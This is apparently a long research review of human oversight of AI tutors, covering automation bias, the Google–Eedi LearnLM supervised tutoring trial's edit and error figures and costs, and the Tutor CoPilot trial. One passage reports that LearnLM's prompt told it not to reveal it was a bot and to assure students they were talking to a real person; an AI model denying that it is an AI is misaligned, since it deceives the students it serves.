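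The study was quasi-experimental. It didn't assign participants purely by chance, so differences between them could explain part of the effect. It is still better evidence than asking students whether they trust chatbots, and it counts against a popular defence of unsupervised AI tutors, that students can always look things up. Students need a reason to suspect an error before they check, and a student asking about a concept usually doesn't know it well enough to suspect one.

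The direction of the error probably also matters. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that deliberately made an automatic grader mark some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Some participants, probably those more engaged with the material, suffered less when the grader marked their right answers wrong. A student who understands the work can recheck it and see that the grader was wrong, but a student whose wrong answer is marked right has no obvious reason to look again. A lenient tutor may therefore need human review more than a strict one, even if both make the same number of errors.

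### How often teachers and other reviewers notice

Knowing the material should help teachers catch more errors than students do, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice them. Experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors.

Teachers' opinions of AI feedback are also an unreliable measure of its quality. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received feedback on a learning goal for a mathematics lesson and guessed whether an expert, a fellow trainee or an LLM had written it. They recognised the LLM's feedback 36% of the time, when chance would give about 33%. Their guesses correlated with the length of the feedback but not its quality. They also rated the LLM's feedback more highly when they thought a human had written it.

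The trainees' use of the feedback is more encouraging. When revising the learning goal, they used more of the LLM's suggestions than any other source's. How much they used was significantly associated only with the quality of the feedback, not with who they believed wrote it. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, so the study didn't test whether trainees would catch them. But it suggests that a school judging the quality of an AI tutor's drafts should give more weight to what tutors change and keep than to how they rate the drafts in a survey.

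*Is That Clear?* (November 2026), an experiment outside tutoring, measured how often people noticed errors in AI responses and how often they asked for them to be fixed. Participants read responses with planted violations and could request changes. In the version where the model asked no clarifying questions, they said they had noticed the specific problem in 50% of the faulty responses, or 73% counting those where they suspected something was wrong but couldn't say what. They named the problem in a request for changes in only 38%.

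A reviewer may have useful doubts about many more errors than they correct. The correction formula counts every error left unchanged as unrepaired, even if the reviewer had doubts about it. An approve button and an edit box don't offer much to a reviewer who suspects a problem but can't yet say what to edit, so a quick way to hold the message or ask a colleague would help.

These rates come from different tasks, so averaging them wouldn't make sense. They do suggest that it's optimistic to expect a reviewer who has seen every message to catch most errors.

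### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may overlook signs of an error, or they may see the signs and assume that the machine is right. In an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer errors.

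The classic research comes from aviation and similar control tasks. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises work by Skitka and colleagues in which people using a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. They missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report, and followed its wrong directions nearly every time. These figures are too extreme to apply to tutoring, because a tutor can read a message and judge it, while someone monitoring instruments relies on an alarm to know that anything has happened.

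Automation bias also seems weaker when people know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little knowledge of the subject or stake in the answer. The four without such evidence all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. But the experts also knew more about the subject, so expertise could equally be the reason.

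A tutor who reviews messages for students they know is more like the experts, but the same tutor may behave more like the online workers when approving hundreds of messages a shift for students they will never meet. Students have a stake in the answer but little expertise, and the Stevens experiment suggests that a stake isn't enough.

### Ways to make people check more carefully

If extra work discourages people from fixing errors, the simplest remedy is to let a human tutor reject a bad draft and get another with one click, without writing a replacement. This could also encourage needless rejections, which matter when most drafts are good.

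Another approach is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies, and notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. This is a reason to show new reviewers realistic errors during training. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" seems less promising, because it applies equally to every message and might make reviewers more suspicious even of correct drafts. A specific warning would be more useful, such as telling tutors that the model tends to approve wrong steps.

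The same report also mentions getting users to think slowly and deliberately. One way is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. On a tutoring platform, the tutor might have to mark the student's step as right or wrong before reading the AI's draft. The medical studies that used this procedure suggest a possible drawback. Where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, they mostly kept their first answer, even when it was wrong. Judging first may therefore protect people from the AI's errors by making them less willing to accept its advice. Those studies had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much of this reluctance the procedure caused. In tutoring, the procedure would also delay every reply to the student.

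Highlighting only the AI's uncertain passages would direct attention to where it might be needed without slowing everything down, but it would miss errors the AI states confidently. In the audit of question-answering agents from six labs, most of the wrong answers came with high stated confidence. Reviewers using a tool that highlighted only low-confidence answers might have taken the lack of a mark on those errors as reassurance.

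*Is That Clear?* tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when it asks them clarifying questions. People who got these questions named the planted error in 30% of faulty responses, compared with 38% for those who got none, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who got questions named 23% of the errors close to the subject of a question, compared with 37% of the others. Perhaps people assume that a model will get right whatever it asked about. If an AI tutor asks a student "did you multiply both terms by 3?" and then misreads the reply, both the student and a human tutor reviewing the conversation could make the same assumption and miss the error.

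## Tutors who approve or rewrite every AI message

The best evidence on draft review, in which a tutor vets each of the model's messages, comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. The paper reports a trial that Google and Eedi ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 students aged 13 to 15. The model was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching.

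Students did about as well with LearnLM and a supervisor as with a human tutor, and possibly better. But no student used LearnLM without a supervisor, so nobody knows how much the supervision contributed.

### From a wrong answer to a sent message

Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. In the trial, a tutoring session began when a student got the first question of a short unit wrong. An alert went to a team of on-call tutors, and one of them opened a chat.

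In supervised sessions, the platform then filled in a prompt for LearnLM. The prompt contained the question, the wrong answer, the likely misconception, an explanation of the correct answer, and the student's first name, year group and predicted quiz score. It also included instructions to keep messages short and use British English, along with sample replies, some of them for students who were rude or wanted to leave. It contained nothing about earlier tutoring sessions, so LearnLM couldn't acknowledge that a student had come back.

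The tutor revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own. Because LearnLM based each draft on the conversation so far, one edit could affect all the messages that followed.

The student's screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was involved, although students had learned during the consent process that tutors might use AI. The prompt instructed LearnLM not to reveal that it was a bot, and one sample reply reminded rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That reminder is roughly true when a tutor approves every message, but it would be false if a school kept the prompt and removed the tutor.

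### Random assignment of students and sessions

The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive pre-written hints and 74 to receive live tutoring. Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM. A student could therefore get messages written by a tutor for one question and by LearnLM for the next, and the same tutors did both jobs, often within the same hour.

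The comparison between LearnLM and human tutors is fairly efficient because both helped the same students. The main analysis included 467 supervised LearnLM sessions and 504 sessions with a human tutor alone.

The comparison with hints is weaker than it might seem from the 3,301 recorded hints, because the researchers assigned only 165 students. Students could also cancel a tutoring session before the first message and get a hint instead, and the researchers counted these cases as hints. They adjusted for students' earlier performance, but students who cancel may also be less patient or less interested.

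### What the tutors changed

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts. Tutors approved 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. The approval figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts with changes of only one or two characters, usually a deleted emoji. Eedi's November 2025 press release gives this figure as 82.3%, which doesn't match the paper. This may be a slip, since 17.7% of the edits in the paper changed ten characters or fewer, and 100 minus 17.7 is 82.3.

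| Main reason for the change | Share of edits | Share of all drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | 11% | LearnLM asked a student to explain a correct answer; the tutor gave the explanation instead |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | 9% | LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context"; the tutor asked how many students were in the class |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 5% | The tutor changed "Okay" to "Great" |

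The paper's main text gives pacing and tone as the tutors' two main reasons for stepping in, but its appendix shows that clarity was a more common reason than tone. The tutors did more than add empathy to the AI's teaching. A third of their edits changed what the message said, though few of these corrected an outright error.

All five tutors the researchers interviewed complained about pacing. LearnLM would keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to leave. The prompt probably caused some of this, because it let LearnLM either return a student who knew the answer to the lesson or "dig deeper" in case they were guessing. Craig Barton of Eedi writes in *AI in Education #7* that the larger edits tended to come at the end of conversations, when the tutor decided the student was ready to move on. A firmer rule, such as asking one follow-up question and then stopping,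 might have prevented many of these edits with almost no effort. A rule for recognising when a particular student has had enough would be harder to write.

A high approval rate can reflect reviewers' reluctance to edit as well as the quality of the drafts. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied 117 teachers who reviewed 1,349 AI drafts of feedback on students' short written answers. The teachers accepted 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, close to the figure on Eedi. But 57 of the teachers never changed a draft, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds or more of theirs. The average teacher saw only about 12 drafts, so chance and differences between the drafts explain some of this variation, but the range is wide enough to suggest that some teachers are much more inclined to edit than others.

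Teachers who edited a draft mostly shortened it, from 48 words to 41 on average, and often replaced an explanation with a plain correction. Borchers and colleagues warn against assuming that such changes improve the feedback, since teachers can hold mistaken beliefs about learning. The Eedi paper doesn't report how often each tutor edited, so it's unclear whether all 17 checked carefully.

### Where the 0.1% error rate comes from

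Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* says that only 0.1% of LearnLM's messages contained factual errors. Eedi's press release attributes the same figure to "a full audit of all AI-generated messages". The figure reflects errors in five drafts. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and one contained a stray Chinese word. The other three got a detail of the conversation wrong, such as saying that a student had chosen "certain" when the option was "impossible".

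The researchers only counted the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved, but they examined the 926 that tutors changed. An AI model sorted the edits by purpose, and two researchers then refined the categories. Two expert tutors reviewed every pair of original and edited messages, and the team searched the results for errors and harmful content. All five errors came from the 926 changed drafts, but the researchers calculated the 0.1% error rate by dividing by all 3,617 drafts.

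This method misses any error that a tutor approved, so LearnLM's error rate is at least 0.1%. Tutors may also have missed harmful messages, although none were found.

The true error rate may be above this minimum, depending on what share of errors the tutors noticed, which the trial didn't measure. If they noticed half, LearnLM made about 10 errors, or 0.3% of drafts. If they noticed only one in ten, it made 50, or 1.4%. Even that would be fairly low, perhaps because the platform gave LearnLM the right answer and the likely misconception. But students would have seen every error the tutors missed, unlike the five they fixed.

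A second tutor could settle this with little work by reading a random sample of approved drafts, without knowing that anyone had approved them. If that tutor found no errors in 300 drafts and missed none, the error rate among approved drafts would very likely be below 1%. Planting some errors in the sample would show how often the second tutor misses them.

The difference between 0.1% and 1% would matter a lot to a school that used the tutor without supervision. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* estimates that a student who exchanged 50 messages in every mathematics lesson would see about 12 errors a year at the trial's reported rate. If the true rate were ten times higher, the student would see about 120.

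### What happened to students' learning

The researchers recorded how students did on the retry of the original question and on the transfer question at the start of the next unit. They also recorded whether students got any later question in the unit right, counting the retry. Brackets show 95% credible intervals, ranges that have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

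| Outcome | Supervised LearnLM | Human tutor alone | Pre-written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] |
| Transfer to the next unit | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] |

Both kinds of tutoring were far better than hints at helping students correct a mistake. Barton suggests this is unsurprising, since a student can click past a hint in two seconds but can't ignore a conversation as easily.

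The difference in transfer is more interesting but much less certain. Students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM session than after one with a human tutor alone, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The true effect could be a large advantage, nothing, or a slight disadvantage. The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM sessions were better for transfer. That's a good reason to run a larger trial, but it doesn't establish that AI tutors are better than human ones. By the usual calculation, a trial would need about 1,200 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.5 points, and this comparison had only 328 of one kind and 376 of the other.

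If the advantage is real, LearnLM's questioning may explain it. Bibi Groot, who co-led the research for Eedi, suspects that experienced tutors tended to identify and fix misconceptions as fast as they could. LearnLM was prompted to make students work out where they had gone wrong.

Another possible explanation is that students spent longer on the problem with LearnLM. The paper's cost estimate puts the average supervised LearnLM session at 5.1 minutes and the average session with a human tutor at 3.9. If those timings hold for the trial, the LearnLM sessions were almost a third longer.

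Longer sessions could also have affected which students were measured. The transfer analysis included only students who started the next unit on the same day, after 70% of the LearnLM sessions and 75% of the human ones. If slower students ran out of time more often after LearnLM sessions, the LearnLM students who remained in the analysis would have been slightly stronger. But the difference between 70% and 75% is small enough to be chance.

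### What did the edits add?

Without an unsupervised group, the trial can't show whether the edits helped. Its results would be consistent with the edits producing the whole advantage, if students using LearnLM alone would have scored 60% on transfer, or with the edits doing harm, if those students would have scored 70%.

Many students in the LearnLM group must have had a conversation that a human altered at some point, even though the approval rate for individual messages was 74.4%. That rate therefore doesn't show that LearnLM would have done nearly as well alone. If a session has eight drafts and each independently has a 25.6% chance of being changed, only about 9% of sessions will have no changes. The edits probably clustered in certain sessions, so the true share was higher. Looking only at the unaltered sessions wouldn't show how well LearnLM does alone either, because those were probably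 the easiest ones.

The edits may also have done harm. If Groot is right that students learned more because LearnLM made them explain their thinking, then the most common type of edit sometimes removed what was helping. In the table's example of a pacing edit, the tutor gave the explanation that LearnLM had asked the student for. On the other hand, a student who is fed up may learn nothing from another question and be less willing to accept help next time. The tutors could see how the student was replying, so they may well have been right to stop asking questions. The effect of these edits probably varied between students, and the average could be positive or negative.

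The approval rate is some evidence that AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own, but the learning results aren't, because no student learned from LearnLM without a human tutor checking its messages. Stanford SCALE's summary, *Research Notes*, overlooks this limit when it says the results suggest that AI can be reliable "on its own". A reader commenting under the No More Marking article more accurately describes the trial as a test of "human, AI-assisted tutoring". The reader adds that the comparison was uneven, because tutors checked LearnLM's messages, but nobody checked the tutors' own.

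The US and Brazilian essay trials don't fill this gap, because neither compared the same AI feedback with and without human corrections.

Unsupervised AI tutors can do well, at least with adults. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) studied 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, who were preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Each spent an hour on practice questions with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Nobody reviewed the AI's messages. Participants with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those with no tutor, and by 0.6 points less than those with a human tutor. The 0.6-point difference was small enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence.

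This result weakens the case that an AI tutor needs someone to check every message to teach well. But it may not apply to 13-year-olds in a compulsory mathematics lesson. Northcutt and colleagues excluded sessions in which participants made little effort, switched browser tabs frequently or didn't finish. When Eedi's tutors edited the pacing, they were most often trying to help disengaged students like these.

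Eedi could measure the value of the edits without knowingly sending students anything false. Tutors would edit as usual but mark each change as essential if the draft was wrong or might upset someone, and as optional otherwise. The platform would always send the essential changes, but for optional ones it would choose at random between the original and the edited version. This would show whether the changes to pacing and tone help students learn.

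### Crossover, short follow-up and the developers' role

Tutors moved between supervising LearnLM and working alone, so what they learned in one role could affect how they worked in the other. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new teaching ideas from LearnLM. The researchers acknowledge that this might have made the measured difference between the two kinds of session smaller than the true one.

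Having the same tutors work with and without AI suggestions might also have made the difference larger. One tutor reported "being disappointed" when a session came without suggestions, and a disappointed tutor may put in less effort. Tutors supervising several chats may also have had less attention for a chat they had to write themselves.

The follow-up was very short, since the transfer question came later the same day. Each student also received both kinds of tutoring, so the trial can't show the effect of using either one for months. The researchers accept both points and recommend giving each student one kind of tutoring for several months, followed by an outside assessment. A short trial can find a benefit that soon fades or miss one that builds up slowly. Barton reports that an earlier two-year trial of Eedi's ordinary platform found no clear benefit after six months, but an effect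 of 0.17 standard deviations after twelve months and about 0.3 after twenty-four.

The researchers also doubt that the results would carry over to subjects such as history or literature. LearnLM worked from questions with exact answers and known misconceptions, which those subjects rarely have.

Google made the model, Eedi runs the platform, and their staff ran the trial and analysed the data. Both companies benefit from a good result. The paper partly makes up for this by calling the trial exploratory and publishing its unadjusted results, full prompt and all five errors, which is enough for outsiders to find most of the problems described here. Eedi's press release, however, quotes its chief executive as calling the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver this quality of teaching at a price everyone can afford. Eedi's later statements are much closer to the evidence.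 Barton wrote that the research was "not definitive proof that AI tutoring works", and *Launched*, Eedi's post about the next trial, calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

### What supervision costs

After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation to estimate whether supervising LearnLM lets a tutor help more students. Six tutors did their normal job while six others played students and opened a new chat every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or a minute passed without activity. At that point, tutors who wrote their own messages had an average of 2.3 chats open, and those who supervised LearnLM had 3.5.

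Supervised sessions also took longer, which offsets part of the gain. The number of sessions per hour is the number running at once, multiplied by 60 and divided by the length of a session in minutes.

| | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per session | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Sessions at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Tutor's pay per session, at £35.29 an hour | £0.997 | £0.857 |
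| Model fees per session | none | £0.0037 |
| Total cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervision reduced the cost by 13.6%, but the saving depends on tutors handling enough chats at once. A supervising tutor must keep about 3.0 going at the same time to match the 35.4 sessions an hour of a tutor working alone (35.4 × 5.1 ÷ 60). With 2.5 at once, a supervised session would cost £1.20, about a fifth more than an ordinary one. Supervision would save no money in a lesson where few students ask for help.

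These estimates are rough because they come from six tutors and role-played students, and assume that tutors could sustain the number of chats they had at their breaking point. The paper also gives conflicting sources for the session lengths, the simulation in its text and the main trial in its table. The researchers call the exercise informal and say a proper test would give the two jobs to separate groups of tutors.

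A bigger worry is that the saving may come from less careful checking. If a session has about eight drafts, a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour checks about 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. In that time the tutor has to read the student's reply, compare the draft with the problem and, in about a quarter of cases, change it. The simulation measured how many chats tutors could handle, but not how many errors they missed.

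Model fees are about 0.4% of the total cost, and a session without the supervisor would cost less than a penny, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing. A better model would be worth paying for if it needed fewer edits, since the fee could rise more than thirtyfold before a supervised session cost as much as an ordinary one.

At about 86p a session, supervising the trial's 467 LearnLM sessions would have cost about £400, or roughly 43p per edit and £80 per factual error the tutors caught. £80 is a lot to pay for a correction such as changing "certain" to "impossible" in one message. The supervision is much easier to justify if the 410 or so pacing edits helped students, but nobody has measured whether they did.

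Eedi apparently plans to stop checking every message eventually. Barton describes a move towards letting the AI run by itself, with a human moderator who steps in when the system flags a conversation that is going wrong. This would greatly reduce the cost, but it would depend on how well the system flags problems. Irritated replies from a student might be fairly easy to detect, but a fluent message that misquotes the student's answer would probably be harder, and most of the five known errors were of this kind.

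### The trials that follow

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger UK trial in April 2026, with 1,525 students in 10 schools. It compares standard Eedi content, human tutors alone and two versions of a supervised AI tutor. One version has information only about the current question, and the other also has the student's history. The plan, registered as *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), fixes two of the earlier problems because each student stays in one group throughout and the main outcome is a standardised mathematics test from another company.

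Tutors will rotate through the groups from day to day, so the plan doesn't remove crossover between them. It also has no unsupervised group, since a human tutor reviews every message from both versions of the AI. The results should therefore show whether supervised AI tutoring beats human tutoring over a term, but not whether the supervision is necessary. Barton expected results by September 2026, but none appear to be public as of early December.

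Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes a trial planned for the 2026–27 school year with at least 500 middle-school students in two US districts, funded by Accelerate, an education nonprofit. The trial will measure the cost of running the system as well as its effect on learning, which should improve on the simulation. Eedi says its tutor uses human supervision, and the announcement doesn't mention a group without it. The announcement calls the study Eedi's first randomized trial in the US and doesn't mention a different US trial that Eedi had announced with the education company Imagine Learning in November 2025.

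The trial closest to testing an unsupervised tutor is much larger and is led from Harvard University. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goel (2026) plans to follow about 15,000 students in 28 UK schools during 2026–27. Eedi's AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the student asks for help. The plan doesn't mention anyone approving individual messages. But the comparison group gets ordinary teaching rather than a reviewed version of the same tutor, so even a strong result wouldn't show what review adds. Comparing the trial with the supervised ones wouldn't show this either, because the students, the comparison groups and probably the AI tutors differ.

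## Tutors who lead the session and call up AI suggestions

In a suggestion design, the tutor leads and the model offers ideas only when asked, so a student can finish a session without reading anything the model wrote.

Most of the evidence on this design comes from Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford researchers built for tutors who teach mathematics by text chat. In a 2024 trial, students did slightly better on a short test at the end of the lesson when their tutor had the tool. That result looks fairly solid, but the reason for it is much less clear, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts.

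### What happens when a tutor presses the button

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen with the problem, a shared whiteboard, a chat window and a Tutor CoPilot button. When the tutor presses the button, the software replaces the student's and tutor's names with placeholders. It then sends GPT-4 the lesson topic and up to ten of the most recent messages.

The ten-message limit protects privacy but somewhat reduces quality. In early tests with limits of five to ten, tutors preferred the results when the model was given more messages. Removing names doesn't make a chat anonymous, because a child may mention an email address or tell a personal story. The model receives only the chat, so it misses anything the student writes on the whiteboard.

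The tutor gets three suggested replies, each based on a different teaching strategy. They can use one as it is, edit it, ask for another version, or open a list of seven more strategies, such as giving a similar problem or simplifying the question. They can also ignore the suggestions and write their own reply. The whole process has to be quick because a child is waiting. In the first pilot, the suggestions took more than 30 seconds to arrive, which frustrated tutors, and the developers sped up the tool before the trial.

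### Turning teachers' reasoning into instructions

The suggestions rely on a method called Bridge, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. To develop it, they collected real chats in which a primary-school student had made a mistake, and two experienced mathematics teachers rewrote the tutors' replies. In weekly meetings, the teachers explained what they had noticed, how they wanted to respond and why. Two other teachers then checked that the resulting method matched how they worked.

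In Bridge, someone judges the type of error (a guess or a careless slip, for example), chooses a strategy, and decides its purpose, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student. These choices go into the model's prompt, and the model writes the reply.

In one chat, a student said that 15 − 6 was 11, and the tutor answered, "That was a good effort." GPT-4 without Bridge wrongly congratulated the student on a correct answer. With Bridge, which gave it a teacher's choices to work from, GPT-4 split 15 into 10 and 5, subtracted 6 from the 10, and added the 5 back to get 9.

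Wang and colleagues asked other teachers to compare replies like these with the original tutor's, without telling them who had written each one. The teachers rated each new reply from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).

| Reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written by an experienced teacher | 1.02 |
| GPT-4, using its own choices | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, using a teacher's choices | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, with no choices specified | 0.51 |
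| GPT-4, using random choices | 0.26 |

GPT-4 did worse with a randomly chosen strategy than with none, which suggests that the strategy has to fit the student's mistake. But it did as well when it chose the strategy itself as when a teacher chose it, so these scores don't show that a person needs to choose.

Letting the tutor choose makes sense because teachers in the Bridge study used a wider variety of strategies than GPT-4, and a tutor knows things the last ten messages don't contain. But those teachers all had at least six years' experience, and the study didn't test whether a less experienced tutor would choose better than the model. It also measured what teachers thought of the replies rather than what students learned from them.

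### The 2024 trial

Wang and colleagues describe their trial of Tutor CoPilot as the first randomized controlled trial of a human-AI system in live tutoring. It ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 in nine schools in a large district in the southern United States. The students were in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) and had scored below grade level the year before. Their tutors worked full time for the company FEV Tutor.

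The researchers randomly gave half the tutors access to the tool. They randomized tutors because the platform matched each student with whichever tutor was free, so the same student might have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next. Stanford SCALE incorrectly says in its summary that the researchers randomly assigned students.

The main result concerns the *exit ticket*, a short test near the end of a session. The tutor can't help with it, and the student must pass to move on to the next lesson.

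| Outcome | Tutor without the tool | Tutor with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Student passed the exit ticket | 62% | 66% |
| Student attempted it | 84% | 86% |
| Student passed, if they attempted it | 73% | 76% |
| Student passed, lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |
| Student passed, less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |

The overall gain of 4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7. This interval is probably a little too narrow, because the main analysis treats a tutor's sessions with different students as independent, although the researchers assigned the tool by tutor. The result holds in an alternative analysis that allows for differences between tutors, which gives a gain of 3.7 points with a slightly wider interval.

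About a third of the gain seems to come from more students attempting the exit ticket, since a student who didn't attempt it counted as not passing. The increase in attempts could be due to chance. If it's real, tutors with the tool may have got through the lesson faster, or just been more willing to start the exit ticket.

The published sample sizes for *Tutor CoPilot* changed between versions of the paper, the first of which was Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024). J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, uses the figures from the November 2025 revision in its summary, *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*.

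| | 2024 version | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors assigned | 900 | 900 |
| Tutors in the study after dropouts | 782 | 783 |
| Students | About 1,800 | 1,013 |
| Tutoring sessions | 4,136 | 4,136 |
| Chat messages | More than 550,000 | More than 350,000 |

The older student figure counts everyone the district put forward, while the newer one counts only those who had at least one session with a tutor in the study. The revision doesn't explain the drop in messages. The number of sessions, which matters most for the main result, and the 4-point gain are the same in both versions.

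### From 4 points to 14

The 4-point gain is an *intention-to-treat effect*, meaning the effect of offering tutors the tool, whether or not they used it. Tutors with access pressed the button in only 599 of their 2,014 sessions, or about 30%, and 149 of the 388 never pressed it during the study.

Wang and colleagues also estimate the effect of using the tool at 14 points. They assumed that access made no difference in sessions where the tutor didn't press the button, so the whole 4-point gain must come from the 30% of sessions where the tutor did. Dividing the gain by that share gives roughly 14 points. Comparing sessions with and without a button press could have been misleading, because tutors may press it when a student is struggling.

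The assumption is questionable because tutors with access also had extra training. They studied slides of real student mistakes with expert-style responses, then practised in pairs, taking turns as tutor and student. Wang and colleagues think the training itself had little effect, since all the company's tutors had already learned similar techniques. They may be right, but if it raised the pass rate by even 1 point in every session, the button would account for only 3 points, and the estimate would fall from 14 to about 10.

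The 14-point increase also applies only to the kind of session in which tutors chose to use the tool. Requiring every tutor to use it every time might raise the pass rate much less. The paper presents the estimate as a rise from 62% to 76%, but 62% is the pass rate for all sessions without the tool. The sessions in which tutors wanted help might have had a lower pass rate without it.

It's also unclear how heavily tutors used the tool. The paper reports more than 2,000 uses, counting each press of the button and each change of strategy. Its supplement gives an average of about 10 uses per session in which tutors used the tool, which would make about 6,000 in total.

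### Did weaker tutors gain more?

The trial's most striking result is the 9-point gain for lower-rated tutors, whose students passed about as often with the tool as higher-rated tutors' students did without it. If this is right, cheap software can make up for much of the difference between tutors.

But the trial doesn't establish that weaker tutors gained more than stronger ones. In the model that produced the 9-point figure, the effect was 5.9 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +13. The difference is plausible, since a good tutor has less to learn from a suggestion, but it could be due to chance.

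The tutors had all worked for the company for at least eight months, and for 21 months on average, so "less experienced" here means less experienced than most of their colleagues. A tutor in their first week might gain more from the suggestions, or be worse at telling which ones to use.

### What didn't improve

The researchers originally planned to judge the tool by students' end-of-year mathematics scores. They switched to exit tickets because students kept changing tutors, which left few with much exposure to the tool. Students who had more sessions with tool-equipped tutors had almost exactly the same test scores as those who had fewer.

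The trial was far too small to detect the effect on test scores that Wang and colleagues expect, so the tool may still affect them. They estimate that a student with 30 sessions a year would pass 1.2 more exit tickets (30 × 0.04). In earlier data, each extra pass was associated with a test score 0.02 standard deviations higher, so the expected gain is 0.024 standard deviations. Detecting a gain that small would take about 16,000 students. The true gain may be even smaller, because students who pass more exit tickets may also attend more sessions or work harder.

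Students' opinions of their tutors and of mathematics didn't change either. They already rated their sessions 4.8 out of 5 without the tool, which left little room for improvement, and they answered the survey for fewer than half of the sessions.

### Why did more students pass?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the tool led tutors to teach better. To test this, they trained programs to recognise seven teaching strategies and ran them on about 241,000 tutor messages. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask students to explain their thinking and about 10% less likely to offer generic praise, such as "That's a good try!"

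Those percentages describe small changes. Only about 3% of tutors' messages ask for an explanation, and tutors sent about 58 messages a session, so a 10% increase comes to roughly one extra request every six sessions. Stanford SCALE's summary wrongly gives this increase as "10 percentage points", which would be a much larger change. For the extra requests to account for the whole 4-point gain, about one in four would have had to turn a fail into a pass, which seems a lot for one message to achieve.

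The changes in how tutors taught also don't match their students' gains very well. The least experienced tutors used less generic praise but didn't clearly use any of the better strategies more often, yet their students' pass rate rose by 7 points. The highest-rated tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, but their students gained little. The 2024 version of the paper reported that tutors with the tool gave away fewer answers overall. The revision, which accounts for the similarity of messages between the same tutor and student, no longer shows a clear difference.

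Better hints and explanations of concepts may be a more likely cause, but the researchers left both out of their analysis because their programs weren't accurate enough at recognising them. In interviews, tutors especially liked the tool's hints and clear explanations, for example of the difference between the mean and the median. A tutor who sends a better explanation could help a student pass without asking any more questions. The extra training and the novelty of the tool could also have contributed.

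The trial can't separate these possibilities because it compared tutors who had the whole package with tutors who had none of it. A third group of tutors with the training but no button would show what the training did. A fourth group, with suggestions from GPT-4 but without Bridge, would show whether the teachers' reasoning added anything.

### Who corrects whom

In this design, the tutor and the AI correct each other. The tutor filters the AI's suggestions, because none reaches the student unless the tutor sends it. The AI, in turn, offers better suggestions than what the tutor would have written.

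Tutors did at least some filtering. They told the researchers that some suggestions were "too smart" for the student's age and that they had to simplify them. But the paper doesn't report how often tutors sent suggestions unchanged, edited them or ignored them, or how many of the suggestions were wrong. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence of how well tutors catch the AI's mistakes. Tutors who need help explaining a topic such as fractions may also struggle to notice when the AI explains it badly.

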